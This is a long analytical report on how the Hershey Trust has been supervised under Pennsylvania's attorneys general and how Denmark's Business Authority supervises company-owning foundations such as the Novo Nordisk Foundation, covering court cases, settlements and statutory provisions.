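They calculated the dollar loss as 25.5% of $10.7 billion, the company's market value at the close on 25 July. But that value already included the jump, and the percentage should be applied to the previous day's value, about $8.5 billion. On that base, the gain was about $2.2 billion, and the trust's 32% share of it was about $700 million. The company's value fell by only about $1.2 billion on 18 September, but investors had already marked the shares down for the chance that the sale would fail.

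The estimated cost is higher if it is based on Wrigley's bid, which was $26.50 a share above the price before the news, or over $1.1 billion on the trust's holding. Klick and Sitkoff preferred not to rely on the bid, because an acquirer's managers may overpay to expand the company they run.

Investors valued Hershey more highly when they expected a sale, but the evidence needs some caution because it comes from a single company, whose share price moves for many reasons. Six of the ten trading days before the announcement also had statistically significant abnormal returns. Three of Hershey's competitors also rose unusually on 25 July, and allowing for this reduces Hershey's abnormal return to 22.6%. The two professors then repeated the analysis on 600 randomly chosen days. The announcement and the withdrawal still stood out clearly, but the injunction's effect no longer met the conventional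 threshold for significance.

### What the share price leaves out

Klick and Sitkoff argue that the jump in Hershey's share price measures the cost of having a controlling shareholder whose board gains nothing personally from better results. They reason that trustees with 77% of the votes should already have made the managers run the company as profitably as a buyer would. But Klick and Sitkoff accept that buyers sometimes pay extra for control of a well-run company too, and that their data cannot separate the two explanations. Which explanation is right makes little difference to the trust, since the trustees could have collected the money by selling.

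It matters more for their larger claim, that blocking the sale made society as a whole $2.7 billion poorer. Hershey's share price would not reflect the losses a sale might cause other people. If Wrigley had overpaid, its shareholders would have lost what Hershey's gained, and if the buyer's savings had come from closing plants, workers would have borne part of the cost.

The school did not have to cut anything either. Hershey's shares closed at $65.00 after the withdrawal, slightly above their price before the news, so the trust lost a possible gain but kept what it already had. It also still faced the risk of depending on one company. The school was teaching no more children at the start of 2005 than in 1963, though the trust had grown enormously. The extra money from a sale would have helped more children only if the trustees had used it to admit them.

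The benefit to the town is hard to price. Klick and Sitkoff divided their $850 million figure by Hershey's population, got about $67,000 per resident, and doubted that local control was worth that much. They suggested that if the founder and the law had really allowed the trust to favour the town, it could have sold its shares and paid the gain to the community. But the deed devoted the trust's income to the school, and Morgan had already refused to let it fund even an institute for needy children. August Memmi, a Derry Township supervisor, described a loss that money would not replace. He told Florida Trend's *Business Beat* that residents' parents and grandparents had worked for Milton Hershey, and that the community would lose part of its identity if the company left.

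The founder's intent gives the town less support than its defenders claimed. He gave local orphans priority in admission to the school, but that did not make the town a beneficiary. Hershey considered selling the company more than once, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust*. In the 1999 case, Morgan had found that the couple's dominant intent was to care for as many children as the income would allow. Their wishes gave him reason to look closely at the sale, but hardly justified putting factory jobs ahead of the school.

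### An attorney general running for governor

Fisher's television advertisements claimed that he had saved more than 6,000 Hershey jobs. Klick and Sitkoff conclude that an elected attorney general usually has little to gain from supervising charities, and in a high-profile case may serve local voters at the charity's expense. They don't think a larger budget would solve this problem, and tentatively favour giving other people, such as donors, the right to enforce a trust.

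The office changed course, but its two positions were compatible because the trust could have diversified without giving up control. Its special shares carried ten votes each, so it could have sold half its holding and kept nearly two thirds of the votes. Morgan asked why the trustees had not proposed such a sale. They would have had to forgo the premium that a buyer pays for control, and the trust would still have held a large stake in one company.

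Rendell's opposition to the sale also suggests that Fisher's personal ambition was not the whole explanation. Any candidate for governor would have had an incentive to oppose it, because Hershey's workers and neighbours could vote in November, unlike the children who might have attended a larger school.

Local control did not protect the jobs for long. In February 2007 Hershey announced that it would close a third of its assembly lines, lay off 1,500 workers (about 12% of its workforce), and open a factory in Mexico. Act 133's rules on notice and proof did not apply, because the trust was not giving up control. Fisher had been able to challenge the 2002 sale because it was the trustees' decision, but closing assembly lines was an operating decision made by the company.

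## What have Pennsylvania's later settlements with the Hershey Trust changed?

Pennsylvania's attorneys general signed five agreements with Hershey's trustees between the 1990s and 2016. The agreements limited trustees' pay, removed half the board, and gave the attorney general's office early notice of appointments and land deals. None of the lasting terms required the trust to spend a larger share of its wealth on children or weakened its control of the chocolate company.

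The same people sit on the boards of Hershey Trust Company and the Milton Hershey School, so each agreement bound them in both roles.

### The agreements before 2006

The earliest agreement, between the trust and the attorney general's office, was to preserve some form of vocational education at the school. The trust had tried to close the vocational programme, which the deed required, and the alumni association had objected. The Commonwealth Court's 2005 opinion in the alumni case describes the episode without giving a date, but places it between 1990 and a dispute of 1999. The programme survived, though *Alumni, Administrators Lock Horns At Hershey School* (Gewertz, 2000) reported that by the end of 2000 the school was giving less weight to trades such as carpentry and printing.

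By then the alumni had a much longer list of complaints, including land deals and the admission of children who were not especially needy. The school hired Richard Thornburgh, a former governor, to examine its spending, and he found nothing illegal. But in December 2001, after investigating for a year, the attorney general's office concluded that conflicts of interest burdened the trustees' decisions and that replacing individual trustees would not solve the problem. It threatened to sue unless the trust changed its structure.

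The resulting agreement of 31 July 2002 barred trustees from the boards of the chocolate company and of Hershey Entertainment & Resorts, the trust's hotel and amusement park business. The parties replaced that agreement with much weaker terms on 27 June 2003.

| Subject | July 2002 | June 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest | No trustee on the boards of the related companies | Ban modified |
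| Admissions | Income limits tied to the federal poverty level | Limits deleted |
| Foster care | Pilot programme in three counties for children at risk of entering foster care | Programme deleted |
| Land | 90 days' notice to the attorney general before a sale, lease or grant of rights | Notice of sales only, with an exemption for land already in commercial use |
| Reporting | Two meetings a year with the attorney general's office | One written report a year |

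The parties said the original reforms were no longer necessary because so many trustees had left after the failed sale of Hershey. This is hard to reconcile with the office's own finding, eighteen months earlier, that new people would not be enough. The alumni tried to have the 2002 terms restored, but the courts held that they had no right to sue.

The trust obtained three seats on the chocolate company's board in 2003, according to the Capital Research Center, a conservative research group that is very critical of the trust. LeRoy Zimmerman, a former state attorney general who had joined the trust's board the year before, then began to draw two salaries. He eventually held paid seats on three Hershey boards and earned about $500,000 a year, an arrangement the 2002 ban would have prevented.

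### The golf course and the 2013 agreement

In 2006 the trust paid a group of local business executives, doctors and lawyers $12 million for Wren Dale, a loss-making golf course near the school. The price was two to three times the value given in an appraisal that Hershey Trust Company had commissioned, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Settlement ends Hershey Trust probe* (2013). The trust then spent $5 million on a clubhouse with a bar and restaurant. The school called the course "buffer land" for students' safety and said that soaring land prices justified the cost.

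The attorney general's office opened an inquiry in 2010, after the Inquirer began reporting on the trust's spending. In 2011 Robert Reese, then a trustee, made similar accusations in court and alleged that several trustees had held an interest in the course. He withdrew the charges when he lost his seat on the board, but the office continued its investigation without public hearings, Nonprofit Issues reported.

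Kathleen Kane, who became attorney general in January 2013, closed the inquiry that May. Her office found the price consistent with fair market value, given how the school planned to use the land, and said it lacked enough evidence to establish a breach of duty. Hershey Trust Company (2013) announced this as a finding of no wrongdoing, which is a slightly stronger claim than the office made. According to a later Associated Press story in the Daily Herald, *State pact with Hershey Trust would limit member pay, terms*, the office did conclude that trustees had received excessive compensation from the school's assets. Kane still settled for new rules and did not ask anyone to return money.

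Under the 2013 agreement, a trustee earned $30,000 a year, plus $4,500 for each board session longer than four hours. The chair received another $10,000 and committee chairs another $5,000. At most three trustees could sit on the chocolate company's board and at most one on the resort company's, and none could sit on both.

The trust also had to give the attorney general 30 days' notice of any property deal above $250,000. That rule would have covered the golf course, whereas the 2002 rule had applied only when the trust disposed of land. Other terms restored part of what the parties had deleted in 2003. The school could admit only poor children who lacked adequate care from a parent, and had to include some who were likely to benefit from vocational training. The trustees promised their "best efforts" to recruit board members who knew about children at risk.

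One rule barred trustees and their families from giving money to candidates for attorney general or for the county court, both of which supervise the trust. Kane had also looked into a $15,000 payment by the trust to sponsor a Republican State Committee event. Her office attributed the payment to an invoicing error.

### The July 2016 agreement

Within three years, the office accused the trust of breaking the 2013 agreement. In February 2016 Mark Pacella, the official in charge of charities, wrote to the trust about "apparent violations" and demanded that three long-serving trustees leave, that the board cut its pay, and that members personally repay hundreds of thousands of dollars in legal fees. He threatened to sue if the trust did not meet some of his demands by 31 July, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Critics Question Whether AG Office Demands Will Reform Hershey Trust*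 (2016).

The legal fees came from the board's investigations of its own members. The board had spent about $3 million investigating whether trustees had traded Hershey shares on inside information, and another $650,000 investigating whether a former chair had broken the conflict-of-interest rules when his son got an internship with one of the trust's investment managers. Both investigations cleared those involved, according to Nonprofit Issues' *PA OAG Reaches New Agreement With Trustees of Hershey School*.

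The Inquirer had also reported that the trust paid its directors $6.9 million over three years, an average of $230,000 a year for each of the ten members. A trustee on the basic 2013 scale would have needed to attend 45 long meetings a year to earn that much, though the total may include fees from other Hershey boards.

The two sides announced a new agreement on 29 July, two days before Pacella's deadline. The attorney general's press release, which FOX43 published, lists these main terms:

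- **Departures.** Robert Cavanaugh, Joseph Senser and James Nevels had to leave both boards by 31 December 2016, and James Mead and Velma Redmond, the chairwoman, by 31 December 2017.
- **Length of service.** No member may serve more than ten years, though the board may extend this by up to one year in exceptional circumstances.
- **Pay.** Directors of Hershey Trust Company receive $110,000 a year, adjusted for the cost of living. The chair may receive up to $30,000 more, and committee chairs up to $10,000 more. Anyone who also sits on the board of the chocolate or resort company may receive no more than $80,000 from the trust company.
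- **New members.** The attorney general must receive 30 days' written notice before the election of a new member, with a résumé that discloses any relationship to existing members.

The notice period gives the attorney general's office time to object, but the press release mentions no power to block an appointment. If the trustees ignored an objection, the office would need grounds to go to court.

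Pacella asked for three departures and got five, although Redmond said that the board had already planned them under its own succession policy. He got much less of what he wanted on money. The agreement called repayment of the legal fees "unwarranted", and the new standard pay of $110,000 was well above the 2013 retainer. On the old scale, a trustee would have needed 18 long meetings in a year to earn that much. The new pay may still have been less than members were actually receiving, and it ended any incentive to hold more or longer meetings.

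### Why critics thought the agreements had failed

Joseph Berning, a graduate who had campaigned for reform, said in July 2016 that the trust was "right back where we started". The 2003 agreement was supposed to limit self-dealing and the 2013 agreement to limit pay, but critics said questionable spending had continued after both. Some had called the 2013 agreement a "whitewash" because it held no individual to account.

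The alumni group Protect The Hersheys' Children objected more to the trustees' lack of expertise. In a 2014 letter to the US attorney general, *Children Suffering Discrimination Over Depression And Other At-Risk Children Need Your Help*, the group complained that a $12 billion child welfare charity had no child welfare experts on its board. It also accused Pennsylvania officials of breaking fifteen years of promises to reform the trust. The letter is one-sided and comes from a campaign group, but the 2013 terms were weak on this point, because a board that promises its best efforts to find an expert can fail to find one without clearly breaking its promise.

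The way the parties made these agreements also weakened them. The attorney general's office could relax a settlement whenever the trustees agreed, as it did in 2003, and outsiders could not ask a judge to stop it. When the office suspected a breach in 2016, it negotiated another agreement instead of asking a court to enforce the old one. Kane was also in a poor position to start a long case because she was under indictment and her law licence was suspended. She resigned soon afterwards, when a jury convicted her in an unrelated leak case.

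### Unspent money and missing records since 2016

The 2016 pay rules seem to have held for at least five years. *America’s richest school serves low-income kids* (Fernandez and Keith, 2021) reports that board members were earning at least $110,000 in 2021. That is what the agreement would produce after cost-of-living increases. The main disputes since then have been about how little the charity spends and whether its own board members can see its accounts.

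By 2020 the trust had accumulated about $1.2 billion in unspent income. Josh Shapiro, who became attorney general in 2017, told a court that this surplus was at the top of his agenda. Under pressure from his office, the trust proposed the $350 million plan for early childhood centres that a judge approved in 2020. The centres were to cost about $55 million a year to run and serve roughly 900 children, according to Fernandez and Keith and WITF (2021). They were the trust's first programme for poor children who do not live in the Hershey area.

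The same court approval let the trust move almost $900 million into an emergency reserve, enough to run the school for 2.7 years. Charities more commonly hold between three months and a year of expenses. The reserve and the centres together used nearly all of the surplus, so the trust kept for emergencies most of the money that critics wanted it to spend. The school replied that a large reserve is prudent for an institution with a single source of income that must last forever.

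The trustees could spend much more without giving up any control. The deed limits them to spending the trust's income, but a 1998 Pennsylvania law lets a charity define its income as between 2% and 7% of its assets, averaged over at least three years. A trustee testified in 1999 that the board had chosen 3%, but the board never adopted the policy. The policy would have freed an extra $166 million in 2019. Over twenty years, the trust spent an average of 2.2% of its wealth a year on the school, about half the usual rate for endowments and foundations.

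Shapiro's office said that nothing prevented the trust from using the 1998 law, but that the choice belonged to the trust. This was legality review in practice, since the office pressed the trustees to spend more, with some success, but did not claim the right to choose a spending rate for them. The school's enrolment doubled between 1999 and 2019, to about 2,100, while its endowment nearly quadrupled.

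The dispute over records began inside the board. Robert Heist, a board member and former chair, sued the school in April 2021 for financial documents that he said officials had withheld for more than a year. He wanted to know why millions of dollars in school operating costs could not be budgeted or accounted for each year. The school called his requests a "fishing expedition". WITF reported that at a hearing that August, the judge asked whether anyone had locked the doors or moved documents to keep Heist out, and whether he had asked for the documents again since suing.

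Heist's complaint points to a gap in the 2016 agreement. The trust must send the attorney general annual reports about the school and its students, but none of the published terms guarantees a board member access to the accounts. A supervisor with a small staff depends heavily on insiders to notice problems, as Reese did in 2011.

The trust's assets roughly doubled after the 2016 agreement, reaching about $23.6 billion by October 2026, according to Tiarsmith's *In 1918, Milton Hershey Quietly Put About $60 Million In Stock* (2026). Its boards elected three new members in January 2026. In March, Hershey Trust Company adopted a 10b5-1 plan, an arrangement for trading a company's shares on terms fixed in advance, according to its *News & Updates*.

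Dave Sunday, a former county prosecutor, has been attorney general since 2025. His office's announcements in the first half of 2026 covered subjects such as AI chatbots and teenagers' use of social media. They are weak evidence of how closely his staff watch the trust, because much of this work is private. Pacella's demands of February 2016, for example, became public only when the Inquirer obtained a letter that spring.

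### Mondelez's two approaches

Mondelez, the maker of Oreos, offered $23 billion for Hershey during the 2016 dispute, and Hershey's board unanimously rejected the offer on 30 June. The trust, which then held 81% of the votes, declined to comment, according to *Mondelez’s Bid May Find Gaps in Hershey’s Armor* (2016), a Reuters report published by Fortune. Some observers thought a divided trust and an attorney general awaiting trial would be less determined to resist a sale. Reuters suggested that the July settlement might give Mondelez the clarity it needed to bid again, but Mondelez ended its pursuit that August.

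Mondelez returned in December 2024, and the trust reportedly turned down a preliminary offer as too low. Tiarsmith credits the trust with blocking both bids. That description fits 2024 better than 2016, when the company's board publicly refused the bid, although no buyer could have succeeded without the trust's votes.

The state did not formally use its power over a sale in either year. The trustees never proposed a sale, so the attorney general had nothing to challenge under Act 133, the 2002 law on sales of control.

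The law may still have discouraged both sides. A buyer has to offer enough to persuade the trustees and then risk months of litigation over whether the sale is necessary, which a high price alone does not prove. But the trust also had its own reasons to refuse. It had stopped a combination with Cadbury in 2007 and kept Hershey from bidding for Cadbury in 2010. A law about selling control cannot explain the 2010 refusal, because Hershey would have been the buyer.

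### Pay, conflicts, board seats and shares

Since 2003, the attorney general's office has mostly regulated how trustees benefit from their positions. Rules on pay, travel or gifts are easy to write and fairly easy to check, and a supervisor can enforce them without knowing how to run a school or a chocolate company. Spending on children required more judgement, and the office relied on persuasion to influence it.

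The attorney general's office has become more accepting of close ties between the trust and the company through board seats. In 2002 it wanted no trustees on the chocolate company's board. The 2013 and 2016 agreements each allowed three, though the 2016 agreement excluded the school's president and the trust company's chief executive. These limits restrict who can sit on the company's board but not what they decide there.

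Under the 2016 agreement, the trust also keeps its right to vote all its Hershey shares, including in the election of directors. Kane said her investigation was unrelated to the chocolate company and should not influence it. But by removing five of the ten trustees, her office changed who would cast about four fifths of the company's votes, though their successors remained free to vote as they chose.

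## How does the Danish Business Authority supervise foundations that own companies?

The Danish Business Authority supervises commercial foundations mainly by checking that their boards follow the law and the foundations' charters. It can order a board to correct a breach, reduce the board's pay, remove unsuitable members and refuse consent to a decision that would endanger the foundation. It can do these things by its own decision, which the foundation may appeal, whereas an American attorney general has to ask a judge for most of them. The authority can give orders only to the foundation's own managers and auditor.

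### Which foundations come under the act

Denmark has about 1,300 commercial foundations, as Eisenberg reported in *Fonde får friere tøjler* ("Foundations get a freer rein", 2026). Until 1985 supervision was voluntary, and founders who wanted it could seek royal confirmation of their charters. In 1982 a committee report proposed one act for foundations in general and another for commercial foundations. Both acts took effect on 1 January 1985 and introduced general rules on matters from a foundation's creation to its accounts and public supervision, as Feldthusen explains in *Et rids over udviklingen i de civil- og skatteretlige regler* ("An outline of how the civil and tax rules developed", 2026).

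The Danish parliament rewrote the act on commercial foundations in June 2014, and the new version replaced the 2010 one on 1 January 2015. According to the legal textbook *Fondenes retsforhold* ("The law of foundations"), the new act modernised the rules in line with company law, made foundations more open and placed stricter demands on their managers.

The *Bekendtgørelse af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde* ("Consolidated Act on Commercial Foundations"), published in the official legal database Retsinformation, sets out the law as it stood in March 2025. Under section 2, a foundation is commercial if it sells goods or services, deals in or lets real estate, or controls a company. The act doesn't apply if the business is small or accounts for only an insignificant part of the foundation's wealth, so a medical charity that lets one flat would normally fall outside it. Section 3 also excludes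 the central bank and foundations that certain other public bodies already supervise. The Danish Business Authority decides doubtful cases under section 4.

Under section 6, if more than one foundation could be said to control a company, only the one that actually exercises decisive influence over its financial and operating decisions counts as its parent. This implies that a parent foundation can influence operating decisions, but the act does not require the authority to approve them.

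### Setting up a foundation and keeping it independent

Founders still create large foundations. Niels Peter Louis-Hansen, one of Denmark's richest people, was due to give his controlling stake in the medical products company Coloplast to a new charitable foundation around 1 October 2026, according to Kristensen's *Coloplast-ejer giver kontrollerende magt til nystiftet fond* ("Coloplast owner gives controlling power to newly created foundation", 2026).

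A new foundation needs a charter that states its purpose, how it will use its profits and how it will choose its board (section 27). It also needs at least 300,000 kroner of base capital, a board of at least three members and an auditor. It cannot acquire rights or take on obligations until the authority registers it (section 30). If the founder contributes shares or other assets instead of cash, an independent expert usually has to value them, but the foundation can generally value securities traded on a regulated market at their average price over the previous four weeks.

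The authority must refuse to register anything that conflicts with the act or the charter (section 15). For three years after a registration, it can demand proof that the registration was lawful and, in special cases, an auditor's statement (section 17). If the foundation doesn't provide these or correct the problem by a deadline, the authority can start proceedings to dissolve it.

Under section 40, the founder, the founder's spouse or partner, and close relatives such as children and siblings cannot together form a majority of the board unless the authority consents. A charter can give members of a family priority for grants, but section 28 limits this priority to people alive when the foundation was created and one generation born later. Neither rule applies to foundations created before 1985, such as the Carlsberg Foundation.

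Independence from the company matters just as much, because executives who chose the foundation's board would be choosing their own overseers. Section 37 therefore bars a controlled company's management from appointing members of the foundation's board, although foundations older than the 2014 act may let management appoint a minority. An executive of the company cannot chair the foundation unless the authority makes an exception. Because this rule covers only executives, it would not stop one person from chairing the boards of both the foundation and the company, as Maria Kraus does at Hershey.

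### Accounts, explanations and auditors

Each year the foundation's board approves the annual report and decides how to use the surplus. It also sends the authority a list of everyone who received a grant (section 80). The public has no right to see the list if the board submits it as a separate document, so for many grants the authority may be the only outsider that can check who got the money.

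The board must also respond to recommendations from the Committee on Foundation Governance. Under the "comply or explain" rule in section 60, the board must state for each recommendation either that it follows it or why it does not and what it does instead. If the committee recommended a retirement age, a board could keep an 80-year-old member as long as it gave its reasons. The authority can order a board to provide a missing explanation, but section 60 gives it no power to make the board follow the recommendation. The committee's text has changed since the act was passed, and *New Recommendations On Foundation Governance* (2025), from the Danish law firm Moalem Weitemeyer, announced a new version in January 2025.

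Auditors do much of the day-to-day monitoring. Under section 74, a foundation's auditor must tell the authority at once about any significant breach of the act or the charter. The auditor must also report a well-founded suspicion that the foundation's managers may be liable for damages or a crime in a matter affecting the foundation, its affiliated companies, their creditors or their employees. This second duty is one of the few provisions in the act that give the authority information from inside the companies, but it covers legal liability, not poor business judgement.

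Under the act, a board needs a good reason to dismiss an auditor early, and a disagreement about accounting does not count as one (section 72). An auditor who leaves early must immediately send the authority an explanation. The authority can also appoint a second auditor at the foundation's expense (section 70).

### Grants, fees and loans

A foundation's board must spend money on the purposes in its charter, though section 77 lets it keep reasonable reserves to strengthen the foundation. If grants are clearly out of proportion to the foundation's means, the authority can recommend that the board consider raising or lowering them. It can order a change only if the size of the grants risks breaching the charter, and it must negotiate with the board first (section 79). The authority could therefore act against a board that kept nearly all its income in violation of its charter, but it could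 not order a board to give away 5% of its wealth instead of 4% just because it thought 5% was better.

Pay for board members and executives must not exceed what is usual for the work, or what the finances of the foundation and its group can justify. The authority can reduce the board's pay if it is too high (section 49). Unlike the pay limits in the Hershey settlements, the Danish rule sets no figure, but it applies to every commercial foundation, whether or not the foundation has agreed to it.

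Section 87 bans loans to the founder, managers and auditors, and to their spouses, partners and young children, except as part of the foundation's ordinary business. If a foundation lends its chair a million kroner to buy a summer house, the chair must return the money with interest at the statutory rate for late payments plus 2%, or at the agreed rate if that is higher. If the foundation cannot recover the money, the board members who took part in the decision can be liable for the loss (section 88).

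The rule on unlawful grants is more lenient, requiring recipients to repay the money only if they realised, or should have realised, that the payment was unlawful. A student who accepted a scholarship in good faith would not have to repay it, even if the board had no right to award it. A decision of September 2017 dealt with unlawful grants, loans and fees together.

Fees raise a particular problem when the chair also works for the foundation, because the chair is then doing work they should be supervising. Section 52 bars a chair from doing work outside the chair's role unless there is a special need and the board asks the chair to carry out a particular task. A decision about Emilie og Peter Lunds Fond concerned a chair who also worked for the foundation. Even if the exception applies, the pay has to meet the test in section 49, so a board needs to justify both the arrangement and the amount.

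### Decisions that need consent

Section 61 requires the authority's consent before a board carries out, or takes part in, an extraordinary decision that could endanger the foundation's existence or leave it unable to comply with its charter. For example, if the charter requires the foundation to keep most of the votes in a company, the board would need consent before selling enough shares to lose that majority. The words "takes part in" could plausibly also cover voting for a merger with the same result at the company's shareholders' meeting.

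Unlike Pennsylvania's Act 133, section 61 protects only the foundation and its charter. Jobs and the local economy are relevant only if the charter makes them so, because section 38 requires the board to serve the foundation's purpose and interests alone. Closing a factory or releasing a new product would rarely need consent under section 61, unless it was so risky that it could ruin the foundation as well as the company.

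Any change to the charter also needs the authority's approval, even if the charter lets the board make changes (section 89). Until the 2026 amendment, a change to the foundation's purpose or grants needed the consent of the Civil Affairs Agency as well. After negotiating with the board, the authority can itself alter a provision that has become unworkable or clearly unsuitable (section 90). American courts do something similar under *cy pres*, but a Danish foundation normally deals with an agency instead of a judge.

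### Orders, removal and appeal

If a board breaks the act or its charter, the authority can order the board to correct the breach. Section 24 also lets the authority demand any information it needs for its work. If managers or an auditor miss a deadline, the authority can impose daily or weekly fines until they comply (section 131). Breaches of many rules, including those on pay, loans and consent, carry separate fines (section 132).

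The authority can also decide that the foundation should sue its managers or auditor for losses they caused deliberately or negligently (section 127). If only the board could decide to sue, careless board members might avoid a lawsuit as long as they stayed in the majority.

Board members must leave if they go bankrupt, do something that makes them unworthy of the position, become unable to serve because of long illness, or prove unsuitable. If they stay, the authority can remove them (sections 44 and 45). In special cases, it can order the board to dismiss an executive who is clearly incapable of running the foundation (section 46). The charter determines who fills an empty board seat, but if nobody makes the appointment as the charter requires, the authority does (section 47). A member appointed by the authority would help decide how the foundation uses its votes in a company, but would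 owe their duty to the foundation, not the authority.

For a more serious inquiry, the authority can appoint outside investigators under section 25. They can require the foundation's managers to provide information about the whole group, including its companies, and they report to the authority in writing. The authority pays at first, but the foundation bears the final cost, whereas American charity offices usually have to pay for outside experts themselves. If the investigators recommend dissolving the foundation, its board must call a meeting within four weeks to consider it. If the board refuses, the authority can start compulsory dissolution (section 118).

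A foundation has four weeks to challenge a decision before the Business Appeals Board, an administrative tribunal, or it can go straight to court (section 130). The tribunal does not review some preliminary steps, such as a demand for information or the start of an investigation. This prevents a foundation's board from using administrative appeals to delay an inquiry before the authority has made any findings.

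### How much discretion the board keeps

These powers mostly let the authority check whether foundations comply with the law and their charters. It can use its general power to give orders under section 24 only when there has been a breach of the act, the rules made under it or the charter. A board does not commit a breach by choosing one lawful research project over another, or by keeping a competent chief executive whom the authority dislikes.

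Some rules nevertheless require the authority to judge the quality of a decision. It cannot tell whether pay is "usual", reserves are "reasonable" or a board member is "unsuitable" just by reading the charter. In places, the act leaves the board room for debatable choices by setting a high threshold for intervention. The authority recommends a change to grants only if they are *clearly* out of proportion, and orders an executive's dismissal only if the executive *clearly* falls short.

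The same approach would apply to a foundation's use of its votes. If a board voted for a candidate because he had promised its members a private benefit, the authority could act under section 63, which forbids managers to give anyone an improper advantage at the foundation's expense. If the board chose the weaker of two honest candidates, the authority would find it much harder to establish a breach.

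### The 2026 amendment

The Danish Business Authority sent out a draft amendment for consultation on 22 October 2025, according to Deloitte's *Høringsudkast til ændring af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde mv* ("Consultation draft to amend the act on commercial foundations"). The resulting bill was due to take effect on 1 July 2026 but lapsed when the government called an election, according to *Nyeste lovgivning på fondsområdet* ("The latest legislation on foundations") by Steffensen, a partner at the accounting firm PwC.

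Business minister Martin Lidegaard introduced a bill, L 12, on 25 June 2026. He told parliament in *Skriftlig fremsættelse* (2026) ("Written introduction") that the bill's main aim was to reduce burdens on commercial foundations. Eisenberg reported that parliament had passed it by 6 September and that it was to take effect that month.

The main changes in the bill as introduced, set out in Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde* (2026) ("Bill to amend the act on commercial foundations"), go in both directions:

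| Subject | Earlier rule | Bill L 12 as introduced | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes of purpose, and voluntary dissolution | Authority's permission and Civil Affairs Agency's consent | Authority's permission only | Lighter |
| Decisions on grants | Board decides | Board may let one manager decide, up to a fixed total, until the next annual meeting | Lighter |
| Grants from the current year's surplus | Board attaches a balance sheet, sometimes a new one that an auditor has reviewed | No such requirement | Lighter |
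| Loss of more than half the base capital | Board meets and reports to the authority | Board meets | Lighter |
| Auditors' reports of significant breaches | Not needed if the foundation corrects the breach at once | Always needed | Stricter |
| Extra work for the foundation | Chair may do it only if there is a special need | Same limit for deputy chairs, and short-term tasks only | Stricter |
| Contracts with managers, their partners or companies they control | Foundation must usually be able to document contracts with managers | Board decides at a meeting, ensures market terms and keeps a written contract | Stricter |

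The bill also gives the authority a clearer test for changes to a charter. A foundation can change its purpose or its use of profits if the existing provision is impossible or difficult to follow, or has become unsuitable. Changes to other provisions must be in the foundation's interest and either necessary or appropriate. If the charter gives an outsider a role in running the foundation, such as a university's right to appoint a board member, the foundation normally needs the outsider's consent to remove that role.

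The rules on leaving the board change less than their new wording suggests. The bill collects the grounds for leaving in a single list and adds one, being in a court-supervised financial restructuring. The authority could previously remove members who didn't meet the charter's requirements, and those members now have a duty to resign. Under the new section 45, members must recognise for themselves when they have to leave, and the authority can remove those who don't resign.

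The bill also defines a foundation's related parties more broadly. They include managers' close relatives and companies in which a manager or the manager's spouse or partner has at least 5% of the shares or votes. The foundation must disclose its transactions with them, including the amounts, in its annual accounts. PwC's adviser told Eisenberg that a new disclosure duty could cause confusion and unnecessary bureaucracy. But such disclosures would help outsiders notice when a foundation hires a board member's firm.

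On balance, supervision has become lighter. The stricter rules mostly concern insiders' private dealings, while other changes remove several routine checks and the only second opinion on changing a foundation's purpose. Lidegaard presented ending the Civil Affairs Agency's role as one of the bill's main simplifications, but it also means a board has to persuade only one public body that its founder's purpose is out of date. The written test provides some protection, though it leaves the authority room to interpret "unsuitable".

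The bill could make supervision more demanding by adding to section 38 an express duty for the board to realise the purposes in the charter, "including through grants". Boards already had to make grants for those purposes, so little would change for a foundation that only gives away money. But the word "including" implies that a board may have to use other means too. If a foundation's purpose under its charter were to run a company in a particular way, those means would presumably include the foundation's votes.

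A board that ignored such a purpose could face an order under section 24 or a fine under section 132. The authority would have to show that the board had failed to pursue the purpose, not just that the board could have pursued it better. Whether it could show this would depend heavily on the charter's wording, since a breach of a duty to keep a laboratory open would be easier to show than a breach of a duty to develop medicines responsibly.

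## What did the Danish authority do when the Novo Nordisk Foundation used its power?

In June 2024 the Novo Nordisk Foundation asked the Danish Business Authority whether it needed consent to give 10 billion kroner towards a government plan to turn farmland into nature. The authority's answer does not appear to be public, but the foundation has since begun to award the money. In autumn 2025 the foundation replaced seven of the eight Novo Nordisk directors whom shareholders had elected, and its chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, also became chair of the company. The authority is not known to have opened an inquiry into that change or commented on it publicly.

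### What the charter requires

The foundation's wholly owned holding company, Novo Holdings, controls both Novo Nordisk and Novonesis, which makes biological products for industry. It has 25.5% of Novonesis's capital and 63.4% of its votes. Novo Holdings says it also manages other investments worth 238 billion kroner.

Milton Hershey's deed left his trustees free to sell the chocolate company, but the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Articles of Association* commits the foundation's board to supporting its companies. The first of the foundation's four purposes is to provide "a stable basis" for the commercial and research activities of Novo Nordisk and Novonesis. The others are to support medical research, diabetes research hospitals in Denmark, and "other scientific as well as humanitarian and social purposes".

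The foundation can never sell its shares in Novo Holdings, and its board must stop Novo Holdings from selling any of the ten-vote A shares in either company. The board must also vote against any proposal to narrow the companies' stated purposes, unless two thirds of its own members and the Danish authorities have approved the change.

The charter allows the foundation to give up control of a company in connection with a merger, an issue of new shares or a similar transaction. The board must consider the step necessary to keep the business internationally competitive, two thirds of its members must agree, and the foundation authority, which is the Danish Business Authority, must consent. A merger that ended the foundation's control of Novo Nordisk would therefore need the authority's consent. The charter gives the authority no part in choosing the company's directors.

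The charter does not define "a stable basis" either. A foundation board could claim to be providing stability whether it left a struggling company's directors in place or replaced them before the company's position got worse.

### A grant that the government wanted

The Green Tripartite is a national agreement on farming and land use, under which Denmark is to convert large areas of farmland to nature and forest by 2045. In *Novo Nordisk Fondens beslutninger omkring Den Grønne Trepart* ("The Novo Nordisk Foundation's decisions on the Green Tripartite"), the foundation's general counsel, Munk-Poulsen (2024), later told the authority that the government had approached the foundation about it in April 2024. The foundation's whole board backed the idea on 16 May. On 18 June its chair and vice chair authorised the executives to sign an agreement in principle, and the executives told the government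 by telephone and text message.

The foundation's lawyers wrote to the authority the next day. Plesner's *Anmodning om Erhvervsstyrelsens bekræftelse eller samtykke til ekstraordinær disposition* (2024) ("Request for the Danish Business Authority's confirmation or consent to an extraordinary decision") concerned section 61, which requires the authority's consent for extraordinary decisions that could endanger a foundation or its ability to follow its charter. The lawyers asked the authority to confirm that the grant was not such a decision or, if it was, to consent to it.

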